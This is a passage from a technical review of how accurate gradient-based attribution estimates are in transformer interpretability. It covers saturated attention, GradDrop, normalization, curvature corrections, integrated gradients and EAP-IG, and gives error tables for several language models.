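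Zhang and Wang also recorded how many of the five heads with the largest true effects were among the five with the largest estimates.

| Model | John and Mary | Greater-than | Factual statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 87.6% | 69.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 81.6% | 74.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.8% | – | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | – | 46.2% |

Choosing five of Pythia-410M's 384 heads at random would find only 1.3% of the actual top five on average, so even 31.3% is a large improvement. But checking only the heads with the top five estimates for a factual statement would miss more than half of the actual top five.

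Zhang and Wang measured agreement over all heads with Kendall's τ, the proportion of pairs ranked in the right order minus the proportion ranked in the wrong order. It ranged from 0.35 (about 68% of pairs in the right order) for Pythia-410M on the task with John and Mary to 0.72 (about 86%) for Gemma-2-2B on factual statements. Llama-3.1-8B had a τ of 0.41 on the task with John and Mary.

The combination with the lowest τ was much better at finding the top five heads than the one with the highest (81.6% against 47.3%). One reason is that τ gives every pair of heads the same weight, including the many pairs in which neither head matters. Another is that Zhang and Wang averaged each head's scores over all prompts before calculating τ, which can remove errors that vary from prompt to prompt. The percentages in the table instead appear to be averages of separate results for each prompt. When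 the estimates are used as a filter, τ is therefore less informative than the share of large effects that they rank near the top.

The evidence for using the estimate to choose candidates is fairly strong. Kramár and colleagues' results support this use directly, and the circuits that Syed and colleagues recovered support it less directly. The estimate also worked well for GR00T N1.7 and for the task with John and Mary in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Factual statements need a longer list of candidates, and for π0.5 a list chosen with the estimate would be little better than a random one.

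Much less evidence supports using the estimates as measurements. The estimates for latents in GPT-2 Small come closest to being accurate enough, and the low median errors for attention heads are encouraging for heads with small effects. For the heads with the largest effects, errors of 15% to 20% on the easier tasks may be acceptable for a rough comparison. Determining the size of a head's effect on a factual statement, however, requires an exact measurement.

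## Network components that make the estimate fail

Many of the errors in these tests arise at particular steps in a transformer, where the slope at the base point poorly predicts the effect of a finite change. Some of these steps produce near-zero estimates for components with large effects. Others produce estimates that exaggerate the effect or have the wrong sign.

### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position it can attend to. It scores each of those positions by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key, then dividing by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the value vectors.

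With two positions, the first weight depends only on the difference s between the two scores:

w = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

This S-shaped function is the sigmoid. Kramár and colleagues note that it also applies to longer prompts when only one key changes, because the other scores stay constant. Its slope is w(1 − w), where w is the attention weight. When w is close to 0 or 1, the slope is almost zero and the attention is saturated.

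| Change in s | True change in weight | First-order estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 to 6 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.498 | 1.500 |

In the first row, the head's attention to one position falls from 99.8% to 12%, but the estimate misses 98% of the change. The second-order term is only −0.079, so adding it would barely help, although the reliability score of 4.0 would correctly flag the estimate as unreliable. In the last row, the function starts at its steepest point and then flattens, so the estimate is three times too large.

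The first two rows use the same pair of scores with the base points swapped, so a head can look unimportant when the gradient comes from the clean prompt and important when it comes from the corrupted one. The close agreement in the second row is partly luck, because the slope at the start of the path is lower than in the middle and higher than at the end.

Any function that flattens can cause these errors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of 1 − exp(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so an estimate from that point misses almost all of the rise. The slope at x = 0 is 5, so an estimate from there is about five times too large.

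### The query-key fix

Saturation explains why so many queries and keys had low estimates in the tests on Pythia-12B. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the missed components changed an attention weight substantially. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it:

estimate = Σₖ (new weightₖ − old weightₖ) × (gradient of the loss with respect to weightₖ).

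Suppose a change to the query moves the difference between two attention scores from 6 to −2, and the loss has gradients of −0.3 and 0.2 with respect to the two attention weights. The weights change by −0.878 and 0.878, so the corrected estimate is 0.263 + 0.176 = 0.439 nats. The ordinary estimate is only 0.010 nats.

The head's output is linear in its attention weights when the value vectors are held fixed. The corrected estimate for a query therefore equals the first-order estimate for replacing the head's output with the output the new query would produce. All the remaining error comes from the computation after the head's output.

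Handling queries adds about one attention computation, which combines the queries from one prompt with the keys from the other. Keys are harder because each key affects the head's output at every later position. Recomputing a full set of attention weights for each pair of changed key and query would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using a property of softmax. When one score changes, the other weights keep the same proportions to one another. If the weights are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a new key lowers the first to 0.4, the other two must double to 0.4 and 0.2. If w is the old weight on the changed key and w′ the new one, the change in the whole set of weights is

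[(w′ − w) / (1 − w)] × (e − a),

where a is the vector of old weights and e has a 1 at the changed key's position and 0 elsewhere. The dot product of a with the gradient is the same for every key, so the program computes it once per query and then needs only a few operations for each key. The time then grows with the square of the prompt's length, as in ordinary attention. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

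On the Barcelona prompt, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components. But it only recomputes the softmax directly after the changed query or key. If an earlier head affects the answer by changing where later heads attend, the estimate for that head still uses the slopes of the later softmaxes. This may be why attribution patching so badly underestimated the head in GPT-2 Small discussed earlier. Zhang and Wang identify it as a duplicate-token head, which detects that a name has already occurred. This information influences which name later heads attend to.

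### Paths that cancel

A component's direct effect on the output passes along the residual stream to the final vector while all later components keep their original outputs. Its indirect effect comes from how those later components respond. Ordinary activation patching measures the two effects together.

Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the indirect estimate is −0.9975 and the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. Understating the indirect effect by 5% instead gives a total of 0.0975, almost twice the true value. Cancellation can therefore make the estimate too small or too large, but near-zero estimates do more harm to a filter.

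Kramár and colleagues developed GradDrop to find components hidden in this way. It runs the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. This removes every path through that layer from the estimate. GradDrop then adds the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, because the estimate is always zero when the removed layer is the component's own.

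Suppose the model has 12 layers, the component is in layer 3, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Removing layer 8 leaves the direct estimate of 1.00. Removing layer 3 gives zero, and removing any of the other ten layers leaves 0.0025. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.0025) / 11 = 0.093. This is almost twice the true effect of 0.05, so GradDrop hasn't measured the effect accurately, but it has raised the component's score enough for a filter to find it.

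GradDrop usually has little effect on components without cancellation, because most later layers have little influence on any given component's effect. In a 12-layer model where only two later layers matter, the score is at least 9/11 of the original estimate. It can be much larger than the original only if the effects along different paths largely cancel.

GradDrop's L backward passes take a lot of compute. Each pass is the same as the ordinary one until it reaches the removed layer, so reusing intermediate results reduces the compute to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes, or 6.5 for a model with 12 layers.

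The direct evidence for cancellation is limited. Kramár and colleagues divided the size of a neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect, a ratio that would be 20 in the example above. For the three most important neurons that GradDrop recovered on the Barcelona prompt, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios fit the explanation well, but the third neuron has no direct effect to cancel. Two indirect paths could still cancel each other, but the ratio doesn't measure that.

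Cancellation also varies from one prompt pair to another, so averaging over many pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining GradDrop with the query-key fix for single prompt pairs. For larger sets of pairs, they recommend the query-key fix alone for attention components and the ordinary estimate for neuron outputs.

### Normalization

Normalization layers rescale the residual stream by its size before each attention or MLP layer, and again before the model computes the logits. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, multiplying the final vector x by any positive number s therefore leaves the loss unchanged:

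L(sx) = L(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to s at s = 1 gives

x·g = 0.

Deleting the final vector is the perturbation δ = −x, so its estimated effect is −x·g = 0. But deletion removes everything the model has computed from the prompt and leaves a prediction that depends only on fixed biases. The zero slope is correct for most of the path from x to zero, since shrinking the vector by 90% doesn't change the output. The output changes only when the vector is almost zero, and the gradient at x contains no information about that change.

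The same equation constrains the estimates for deleting parts of x. The final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers, so the first-order estimates of the direct effects of deleting each of these must add up to zero. If the estimate for one is 0.3 nats, the estimates for the rest total −0.3 nats.

This exact result doesn't apply to earlier residual-stream vectors. Doubling the stream at layer 5 doesn't change the next component's normalized input, so that component's output stays the same and is half as large relative to the stream it is added to.

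### Why relative size matters

Normalization also causes errors when one vector replaces another. To first order, it ignores any part of the change that is parallel to the original vector and treats the perpendicular part as if the scale were constant. Kramár and colleagues examine a simplified model that only divides a vector by its length. If the new vector x′ has the same length as x and is at an angle θ to it, the estimate's error in this model is 1 − cos θ, while the true change in the normalized vector has length 2 sin(θ/2). The relative error is therefore

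sin(θ/2) = ‖δ‖ / (2‖x‖),

where δ = x′ − x.

| Length of δ relative to x | Angle | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3° | 2.5% |
| 50% | 29° | 25% |
| 100% | 60° | 50% |
| 141% | 90° | 71% |

A single head usually adds only a small part of the residual stream, so replacing its output produces a small error at this step. Replacing the whole stream can produce a very large one. The length of δ matters only relative to the length of the stream, so a change of length 5 is large in a stream of length 10 and small in one of length 200.

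The error arises because the first-order estimate adds the new direction without removing any of the old one. Suppose the final vector gives a logit difference of 3 in favour of "Mary", and the replacement gives a difference of 3 in favour of "John". The true change is −6. If the two vectors are at right angles and have the same length, the estimated change is only −3, because the estimate leaves the original preference for "Mary" in place.

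Normalization made the estimates poor for the residual stream close to the output. This surprised Nanda and his colleagues, who had expected nearly perfect estimates there because the logit difference is linear in the normalized final vector. Nanda suggests holding the normalization scale constant in the backward pass, a change to the gradient rule that a later section covers.

An experiment on GPT-2 casts doubt on how much normalization contributes to the overall error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the varying scale with a fixed number, one normalization layer at a time, and training the model further between removals. On text similar to GPT-2's training data, the resulting models' losses were only 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than those of the best comparison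 models.

Removing normalization, one of the supposed causes of error, did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching. Normalization is therefore unlikely to be the main source of error in the estimates tested. However, the extra training used to remove it also changed the other layers, so the experiment can't show exactly how much normalization contributed to the error in the original models.

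Normalization did cause errors in a different method in the same study, direct logit attribution, which estimates a head's direct effect on the logits by treating the final normalization scale as constant. In GPT-2 Small, its average error was 49% of the average size of the measured effects, and removing normalization reduced the error to zero. This figure does not apply to gradient estimates, because an ordinary gradient includes the first-order change in scale that direct logit attribution omits.

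### MLP neurons before and after activation

The GELU activation function is almost flat for large negative inputs and almost a straight line for large positive ones. Suppose a neuron's input is −4 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the output measure rises by 0.1 for each unit of the neuron's output.

| Place where the gradient is taken | Change | Slope | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron's input | 6 | −0.00005 | −0.0003 |
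| Neuron's output | 1.955 | 0.1 | 0.195 |

The true effect is 0.195 in both cases. The estimate at the input misses the effect and has the wrong sign, because GELU slopes slightly downwards at −4. In the opposite direction, from 2 to −4, the estimate at the input is −0.651, more than three times too large in magnitude.

Kramár and colleagues use neuron outputs for this reason, and the earlier comparison of median errors in Pythia models supports the choice. Zhang and Wang found that adding the second-order term reduced the error by 56% to 67% for neuron inputs but only by 2% to 7% for neuron outputs. They attribute the small improvement to the nearly linear response after the activation function. A nearly linear response would explain why the original error is small, but not why the second-order term removes so little of it. The remaining error must come mainly from higher-order terms or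 from numerical noise.

Taking the gradient at a neuron's output avoids only that neuron's activation function. The estimate for an earlier attention head still depends on the slope of every later neuron that the head influences. The gradient through a neuron that is currently off is close to zero, even if changing the head's output would switch that neuron on.

For estimates of connections, Kramár and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the query-key fix. It estimates the change in the later neuron's input, recomputes the activation function exactly, and multiplies the resulting change in the neuron's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. When the later component is a single neuron, this adds almost no computation, because the program already has to estimate the change in that neuron's input. They calculated how much computation the method needs but didn't test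 its accuracy.

### Token-like activations in early layers

Nanda suggests that activations in the first layers are too discrete for a linear estimate, which may add to the problem caused by nonlinear functions there. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the token part of the residual stream can take only about 50,000 values at the very start of the model. During training, the later layers process these values and never the points on the line between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary".

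Training determines the model's output at "John" and at "Mary", but does little to directly constrain the slope between them. Suppose the output measure is 0 for one name and 1 for the other. A linear estimate is correct only if the slope at the starting point is 1. The estimate is close to zero if the measure stays flat and then jumps, and too large if the measure rises steeply and then levels off.

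This would also explain the poor estimates for the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into logits. Nanda thinks the first MLP layer adjusts the token vectors to make up for this restriction, and later layers mostly use its output as the representation of the token. If so, its output is nearly as discrete as the token vectors.

The conjecture is plausible, but the poor estimates don't confirm it. The first MLP layer writes to a residual stream that contains little else, so replacing its output also changes the stream by a large fraction, and normalization alone could then cause a large error. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing this layer with later components whose replacements are equally large relative to the stream. If the estimates for the first layer were still worse, relative size couldn't be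 the whole explanation.

### Heads that compensate for one another

In GPT-2 Small, name mover heads copy the correct name to the output in sentences about John and Mary. When researchers remove one of these heads, some later heads, called backup heads, change where they attend and partly compensate for the loss. Zeroing the output of one name mover (head 9 in layer 9) significantly increases the direct contributions of two later heads, one of which normally makes the correct answer less likely.

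The gradient includes the paths through backup heads, but it captures only how those heads respond to a very small change. Suppose a name mover contributes y to the logit difference and a backup head contributes b(y). Removing the name mover lowers y from 1 to 0 and raises the backup head's contribution from 0 to 0.9, so the true effect is −0.1. The first-order estimate is −(1 + b′(1)), where b′(1) is the slope of the backup head's response before the removal.

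| Initial slope of the backup response | First-order estimate | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| −2 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

If the backup head responds only after serious damage, its initial slope is zero, so the estimate leaves out the compensation. If it responds in proportion to the damage, the estimate is correct. If it responds strongly to slight damage and then levels off, the estimate has the wrong sign.

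Nanda argues that these errors can be useful. A name mover is important in the unmodified model, and a large estimate helps researchers notice it even though the model would compensate for its removal. However, a researcher who then checks the head by exact activation patching will find an effect of only −0.1 and may conclude that the head is unimportant. Exact patching measures the effect after the model compensates, while the researcher wanted to know the head's role in the unmodified model.

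The direct effect can be more informative here because it excludes the response of later heads, and it is easy to compute for every component. But Kramár and colleagues point out that it misses components that affect the answer only through other components, including every component before the last token position. They suggest that GradDrop may help with compensation, since one of its backward passes excludes the backup head's layer.

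Redundancy doesn't always cause this problem. When several heads do the same work in parallel without responding to one another, removing one doesn't change the others' outputs, so compensation adds no error to the estimate.

One likely cause of backup heads is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some attention weights to zero and so penalises reliance on a single head. Nanda reports, from anecdotal evidence, that models trained without dropout also seem to compensate, though less strongly.

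### Several perturbations at once

As noted earlier, separate estimates leave out the cross terms that arise when several components change together. If each component i receives an added shift δᵢ while later layers recompute, the joint effect to second order is

Σᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ_{i<j} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The first sum contains the first-order estimates, the second contains each component's own curvature, and the third contains the cross terms. Hᵢⱼ describes how the gradient at component i changes when component j changes.

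Attention scores multiply queries by keys, so the first-order estimate can fail when both change. Suppose a query and a key are single numbers, both equal to 1, and both rise to 3. Changing either one alone raises their product from 1 to 3, as the estimate predicts. When both change, the product rises to 9, an increase of 8. The separate estimates add up to only 4 because they omit the cross term, which contributes the other 4.

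Nanda describes a similar interaction in name mover heads, which combine information about which name occurs twice with information about where each name is. If a corrupted prompt contains neither piece of information, restoring only one may have no effect, even though restoring both recovers the answer. Exact activation patching of one component at a time would also miss this. He recommends choosing prompts that differ in only one feature, so that the other information is already present.

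Measuring all the cross terms among n components takes only n products of the Hessian with a vector, although Zhang and Wang say it would take on the order of n². Differentiating gᵢ·δᵢ with respect to the shifts at all components gives the cross terms between i and every other component at once. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and 144 such calculations would cover them all. If only the total for a group matters, a single calculation with all the shifts together gives the whole second-order part of the joint effect.

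Sometimes the interactions are negligible. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) changed the direct paths from ten neurons in one late MLP layer to the output, and the effect of changing all ten together matched the sum of their separate effects. This is a favourable case because direct paths bypass the later attention and MLP layers, where most interactions could arise.

Interactions also affect methods that replace random groups of components to save computation. Kramár and colleagues estimated a component's effect by comparing groups that contained it with groups that didn't. If the method includes each component with probability p and components interact only in pairs, the estimate is biased by p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. They used 0.01 and 0.03 for p. With p = 0.01, interactions that add up to 1 nat would shift the estimate by 0.01 nats.

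The parts of a single activation can also have opposing effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that one part can have a larger effect than the whole change if the rest moves the output back. For example, if the gradient is g = (1, −1) and the change is δ = (2, 1), the estimated effect is 2 for the first part, −1 for the second and 1 for the whole change.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B with prompts based on film reviews. Replacing the final vector along one learned direction moved the output about three times as far as replacing the whole vector. To first order, the remaining directions must have moved it back by about twice the effect of the whole vector. The training method had rewarded directions for producing large effects, and most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole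 vector. A large estimate for one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that direction alone.

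## Corrections that use more gradients or curvature

The gradient at the base point a contains little information about slopes further along the perturbation δ. Researchers can correct for this by taking gradients at other points between a and a + δ, or by calculating how fast the gradient changes at a. Both methods can make the estimate much more accurate. But correcting each component separately takes more computation than measuring its true effect, and correcting all components together changes what the estimate measures.

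### Integrating the gradient

Let F(t) = L(a + tδ) be the loss when a fraction t of the perturbation is in place. By the chain rule, its slope is

F′(t) = g(a + tδ)·δ,

where g(a + tδ) is the gradient at that point. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in F is the integral of its slope, so

ΔL = F(1) − F(0) = ∫₀¹ g(a + tδ)·δ dt.

This is exact for a perturbation of any size if the loss is smooth along the path. The first-order estimate uses the starting gradient g(a) for the whole path.

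A program can evaluate the gradient only at a finite number of points. The method called integrated gradients therefore replaces the integral with an average over S points:

ΔL ≈ δ · (1/S) Σᵢ g(a + tᵢδ).

Computing the gradient at each point on the path takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The simplest method divides the path into S equal steps and takes the gradient at one end of each, which gives an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/S. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) instead takes the gradient in the middle of each step, which makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/S² with no extra computation.

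In the saturated attention head from the previous section, the score falls from 6 to −2, and the true change in the attention weight is −0.878. With ten steps, the estimated change is −0.833 using the gradient at the start of each step, −0.915 using the gradient at the end, and −0.881 using the gradient in the middle.

### Adding the curvature

The other method stays at the base point and adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

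ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½δᵀHδ.

Zhang and Wang compute the new term with the same method used for the reliability score. They differentiate g·δ with δ held fixed, which gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. This takes two backward passes, one for g and one for Hδ.

For example, suppose the loss is x²y and δ = (0.1, −0.2) at the point (1, 2). The gradient g is (2xy, x²) = (4, 1), so the first-order estimate g·δ is 0.2. With δ held fixed, g·δ as a function of x and y is 0.2xy − 0.2x². Its derivatives at (1, 2) are 0 and 0.2, so Hδ = (0, 0.2) and the second-order term ½δᵀHδ is −0.02. The corrected estimate is 0.18, and the true change is 0.178.

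The remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, the remainder bound given earlier. For large perturbations, the correction can make the estimate worse. If an attention score rises from 1 to 9, the weight rises by 0.269. A single gradient gives an estimate of 1.573, and adding the curvature changes it to −1.335, which has the wrong sign and a larger error.

Zhang and Wang therefore also split δ into K equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each:

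Σₖ [g(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], with aₖ = a + (k − 1)δ/K.

Each step has length ‖δ‖/K, so its error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³). The K steps together have an error of at most

L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²).

This bound holds only if L₃ limits how fast the Hessian changes from the start of every step, not just from a. Using five steps instead of one divides the bound by 25.

Under the same assumption, averaging S gradients taken at the midpoints of equal steps has an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(24S²). For the same number of steps, this bound is four times smaller than the one for curvature steps, and midpoint gradients need no second derivatives. Each curvature step also takes two backward passes, so for the same number of backward passes the bound is 16 times smaller. These are worst-case bounds, but the result is similar for the saturated head, where five curvature steps give −0.920 and ten midpoint gradients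 give −0.881. The practical advantage of curvature is in the single-step version, where all components have the same base point and can share the forward pass and the first backward pass.

### A single gradient at the midpoint

A midpoint gradient can be accurate even without further steps. Expand the loss around a + ½δ. The second-order terms are the same at both ends of the path, so they cancel when one end is subtracted from the other:

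ΔL = g(a + ½δ)·δ + an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/24.

The table compares the simplest methods on the saturated head.

| Method | Estimated change in weight |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient at the start | −0.020 |
| Gradient and curvature at the start | −0.098 |
| Average of the gradients at the two ends | −0.430 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | −0.840 |
| True change | −0.878 |

Averaging the gradients at the two ends misses the steepest part of the curve, which lies between them. The midpoint estimate is accurate partly by luck. Using two midpoint gradients, at scores of 4 and 0, gives −1.071 because one of them falls exactly on the steepest point.

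Tanyel and Ayvaz tested midpoint gradients on real models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured a logit difference and replaced the final vector, so the true effect was the difference between the two prompts' outputs. Most of their test sets contained every prompt pair in both directions, so averaging the ordinary estimates was the same as averaging the gradients at the two ends of each path.

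In this case, theory predicts that the midpoint error is half as large as the error from using the two ends and has the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 combinations of model and task, and the median ratio of the errors was −0.52. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which compresses large logits with a curved function. Its median midpoint error was 6.1%, and removing that function reduced the error to 3.3%.

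The two errors have a predictable ratio, so a weighted average of the two estimates can cancel them. Simpson's rule does this by giving the midpoint two-thirds of the weight and the average of the ends one-third. In the test sets with both directions, it was more accurate than either estimate in all but three cases. On the saturated head it gives only −0.703, because the path is too long for the predicted ratio to hold.

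Tanyel and Ayvaz also replaced residual-stream activations inside six models with up to 1 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the median midpoint estimate was 1.01 to 1.03 times the true effect. The midpoint estimate was more accurate than the base-point estimate at 79% to 86% of the places tested. All of these comparisons average over many prompt pairs, so errors of opposite sign can cancel, and estimates for individual prompts may be less accurate.

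Using the gradient at the midpoint of a change δ removes the second-order error only when estimating the effect of the whole change. If a researcher uses the same gradient to estimate the effect of a part v of δ, such as a single latent, a second-order error of ½vᵀH(v − δ) remains, where H is the Hessian at the midpoint.

### One component at a time or all at once

To estimate the effect of replacing one component, integrated gradients must move that component while the others keep their original inputs or recompute normally, so every component needs its own S forward and backward passes. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt with S = 10, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Measuring the true effects with activation patching takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Separate integration is therefore useful for studying the source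 of the errors, but it doesn't save compute over activation patching. The same is true of computing a separate midpoint gradient for each component.

Researchers who search for circuits avoid this cost by moving everything together. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching (EAP), the method that Syed and colleagues used to score connections. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. For a component with activations a and a′ on the two prompts, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the score as

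(a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a,

where z and z′ are the prompts' embeddings and k runs from 0 to m − 1. The m forward and backward passes give scores for every component.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this helps when the loss is flat near the clean prompt, where a single gradient would underestimate important connections. It also makes KL divergence usable as the output measure, because the divergence's gradient is zero at the unperturbed prompt but not at the blends. Blending requires the two prompts to line up token by token.

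But EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of replacing one component alone. In the earlier example of a query and a key that both rise from 1 to 3, replacing either one raises their product by 2, which a single gradient gives exactly. EAP-IG moves both together, so the average gradient for each is 2 instead of 1, and each gets a score of 4. The scores add up to the joint effect of 8, but each is twice the component's separate effect.

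Blending the inputs causes another error, even with a single component. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, a component outputs h = x², and the loss is h². Changing h from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 1. The gradient with respect to h is 2h, or 2x². Its average over evenly spaced values of x approaches 2/3 as the number of blends grows. The score therefore approaches 2/3 instead of 1, because h doesn't change at a constant rate as x increases.

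*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested a version that interpolates the activations themselves. This avoids the error in the second example but needs a separate interpolation for each layer. Interpolating the inputs instead found circuits that recovered at least as much of the model's performance in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task. A method can therefore find better circuits without giving more accurate estimates for individual components.

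*EAP-GP* (2025) argues that too much of the straight path between two prompts can lie in saturated regions, where the gradients are close to zero. It instead uses the model's gradients to choose a path that avoids these regions. For a single component, the exact integral is the same along every path between a and a′, so a better path helps only by reducing the error of the finite sum. When many components change together, the path also affects how their joint effect is divided among them.

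Averaging gradients doesn't guarantee a stable circuit either. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), measured how much EAP-IG's circuits vary using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The mean was 0.89 for GPT-2 Small on the task with John and Mary, but 0.64 for Llama-3.2-1B on the greater-than task. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.64 means they share about 78% of their connections.

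The error of the circuits varied much less in the Llama models, with a standard deviation of only 4% to 10% of the mean, so different sets of connections could perform about equally well. For plain EAP, the scores also varied more across inputs, relative to their mean, than the measured effects did. Some of the instability therefore comes from the gradient estimate rather than the model.

The curvature correction has a similar problem when components share the calculation. Zhang and Wang define it for one component at a time, which requires a separate Hessian-vector product for each. But they describe an implementation that computes one product for all components together and then takes each component's part of the result. For component i, that part is

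δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

Only the first term is part of the component's separate effect. In the query-key example, the cross terms again make each estimate 4 instead of the correct 2. One could remove the cross terms by giving each δⱼ a random sign, multiplying component i's part by the sign given to δᵢ, and averaging over many repetitions, but this would take more computation.

It is unclear which calculation produced Zhang and Wang's results. They count ten backward passes per head for five curvature steps, the same as for integrated gradients with ten points. Yet they call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B while reporting five-step results for that model. This makes sense only if the heads shared the curvature calculations, in which case the estimates would contain cross terms. Their timings are also puzzling, because scoring the connections in GPT-2 took longer with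 one curvature step (5.8 seconds) than with five (4.5 seconds).

### Corrected error rates

The table gives Zhang and Wang's top-5 relative error for attention heads, with and without correction.

| Model and task | One gradient | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **John and Mary** | | | | |
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
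| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| **Greater-than** | | | | |
| GPT-2 Small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
| **Factual statements** | | | | |
| Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
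| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

Five curvature steps worked very well on the task with John and Mary in four of the five models. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to perturbations too large for a second-order expansion. Five steps prevented this overshoot but left an error of 18.0%.

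Five curvature steps and ten-point integrated gradients take the same number of backward passes. Their errors were statistically indistinguishable in seven of nine comparisons, and the curvature method was more accurate in the other two. Zhang and Wang also claim, based on Pythia-410M with John and Mary, that the curvature method is more accurate than integrated gradients with less than a third of the computation. That comparison uses integrated gradients with 35 points, which had an error of 18.5%, compared with 17.3% for ten points.

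Zhang and Wang also tried Integrated Hessians, a method for measuring how input features interact. It was less accurate than five curvature steps in all nine comparisons. They explain that it gives δᵀHδ a weight of ¼, half its weight in the Taylor expansion.

According to the paper's text, a single curvature step reduces the top-5 error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but the reductions in the table range from 4% to 62%, excluding the overshoot. Zhang and Wang also report a 92% reduction for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, the questionable case mentioned earlier.

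The figures of 72% to 90% match an appendix that reports the median error over all components, not the error for the top five.

| Component | Median error, one gradient | Median error, one curvature step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads, GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads, Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention heads, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
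| MLP layer outputs, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream, GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual stream, Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

A single step therefore works much better for typical heads than for the most important ones. It also greatly reduces error for whole layers and the residual stream, although errors of around 15% remain. For autoencoder latents in GPT-2 Small, it reduced the already small mean error by 82% at layer 5 and 86% at layer 9.

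The correction changes the overall ranking of heads very little, with Kendall's τ changing by no more than 0.015 in any test, but it does move some important heads. In GPT-2 Small, a duplicate-token head that attribution patching ranked 27th rose to 12th, although its estimated effect was still only about half the true value. On the greater-than task in the same model, five curvature steps raised the share of the true top five heads found from 70% to 83%.

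Zhang and Wang also used the corrected estimates to build circuits for the *MIB* benchmark. Five curvature steps gave better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings. They calculated the corrected estimates separately for each connection, so EAP-IG still takes far less compute for a large model.

### Errors that integration should remove

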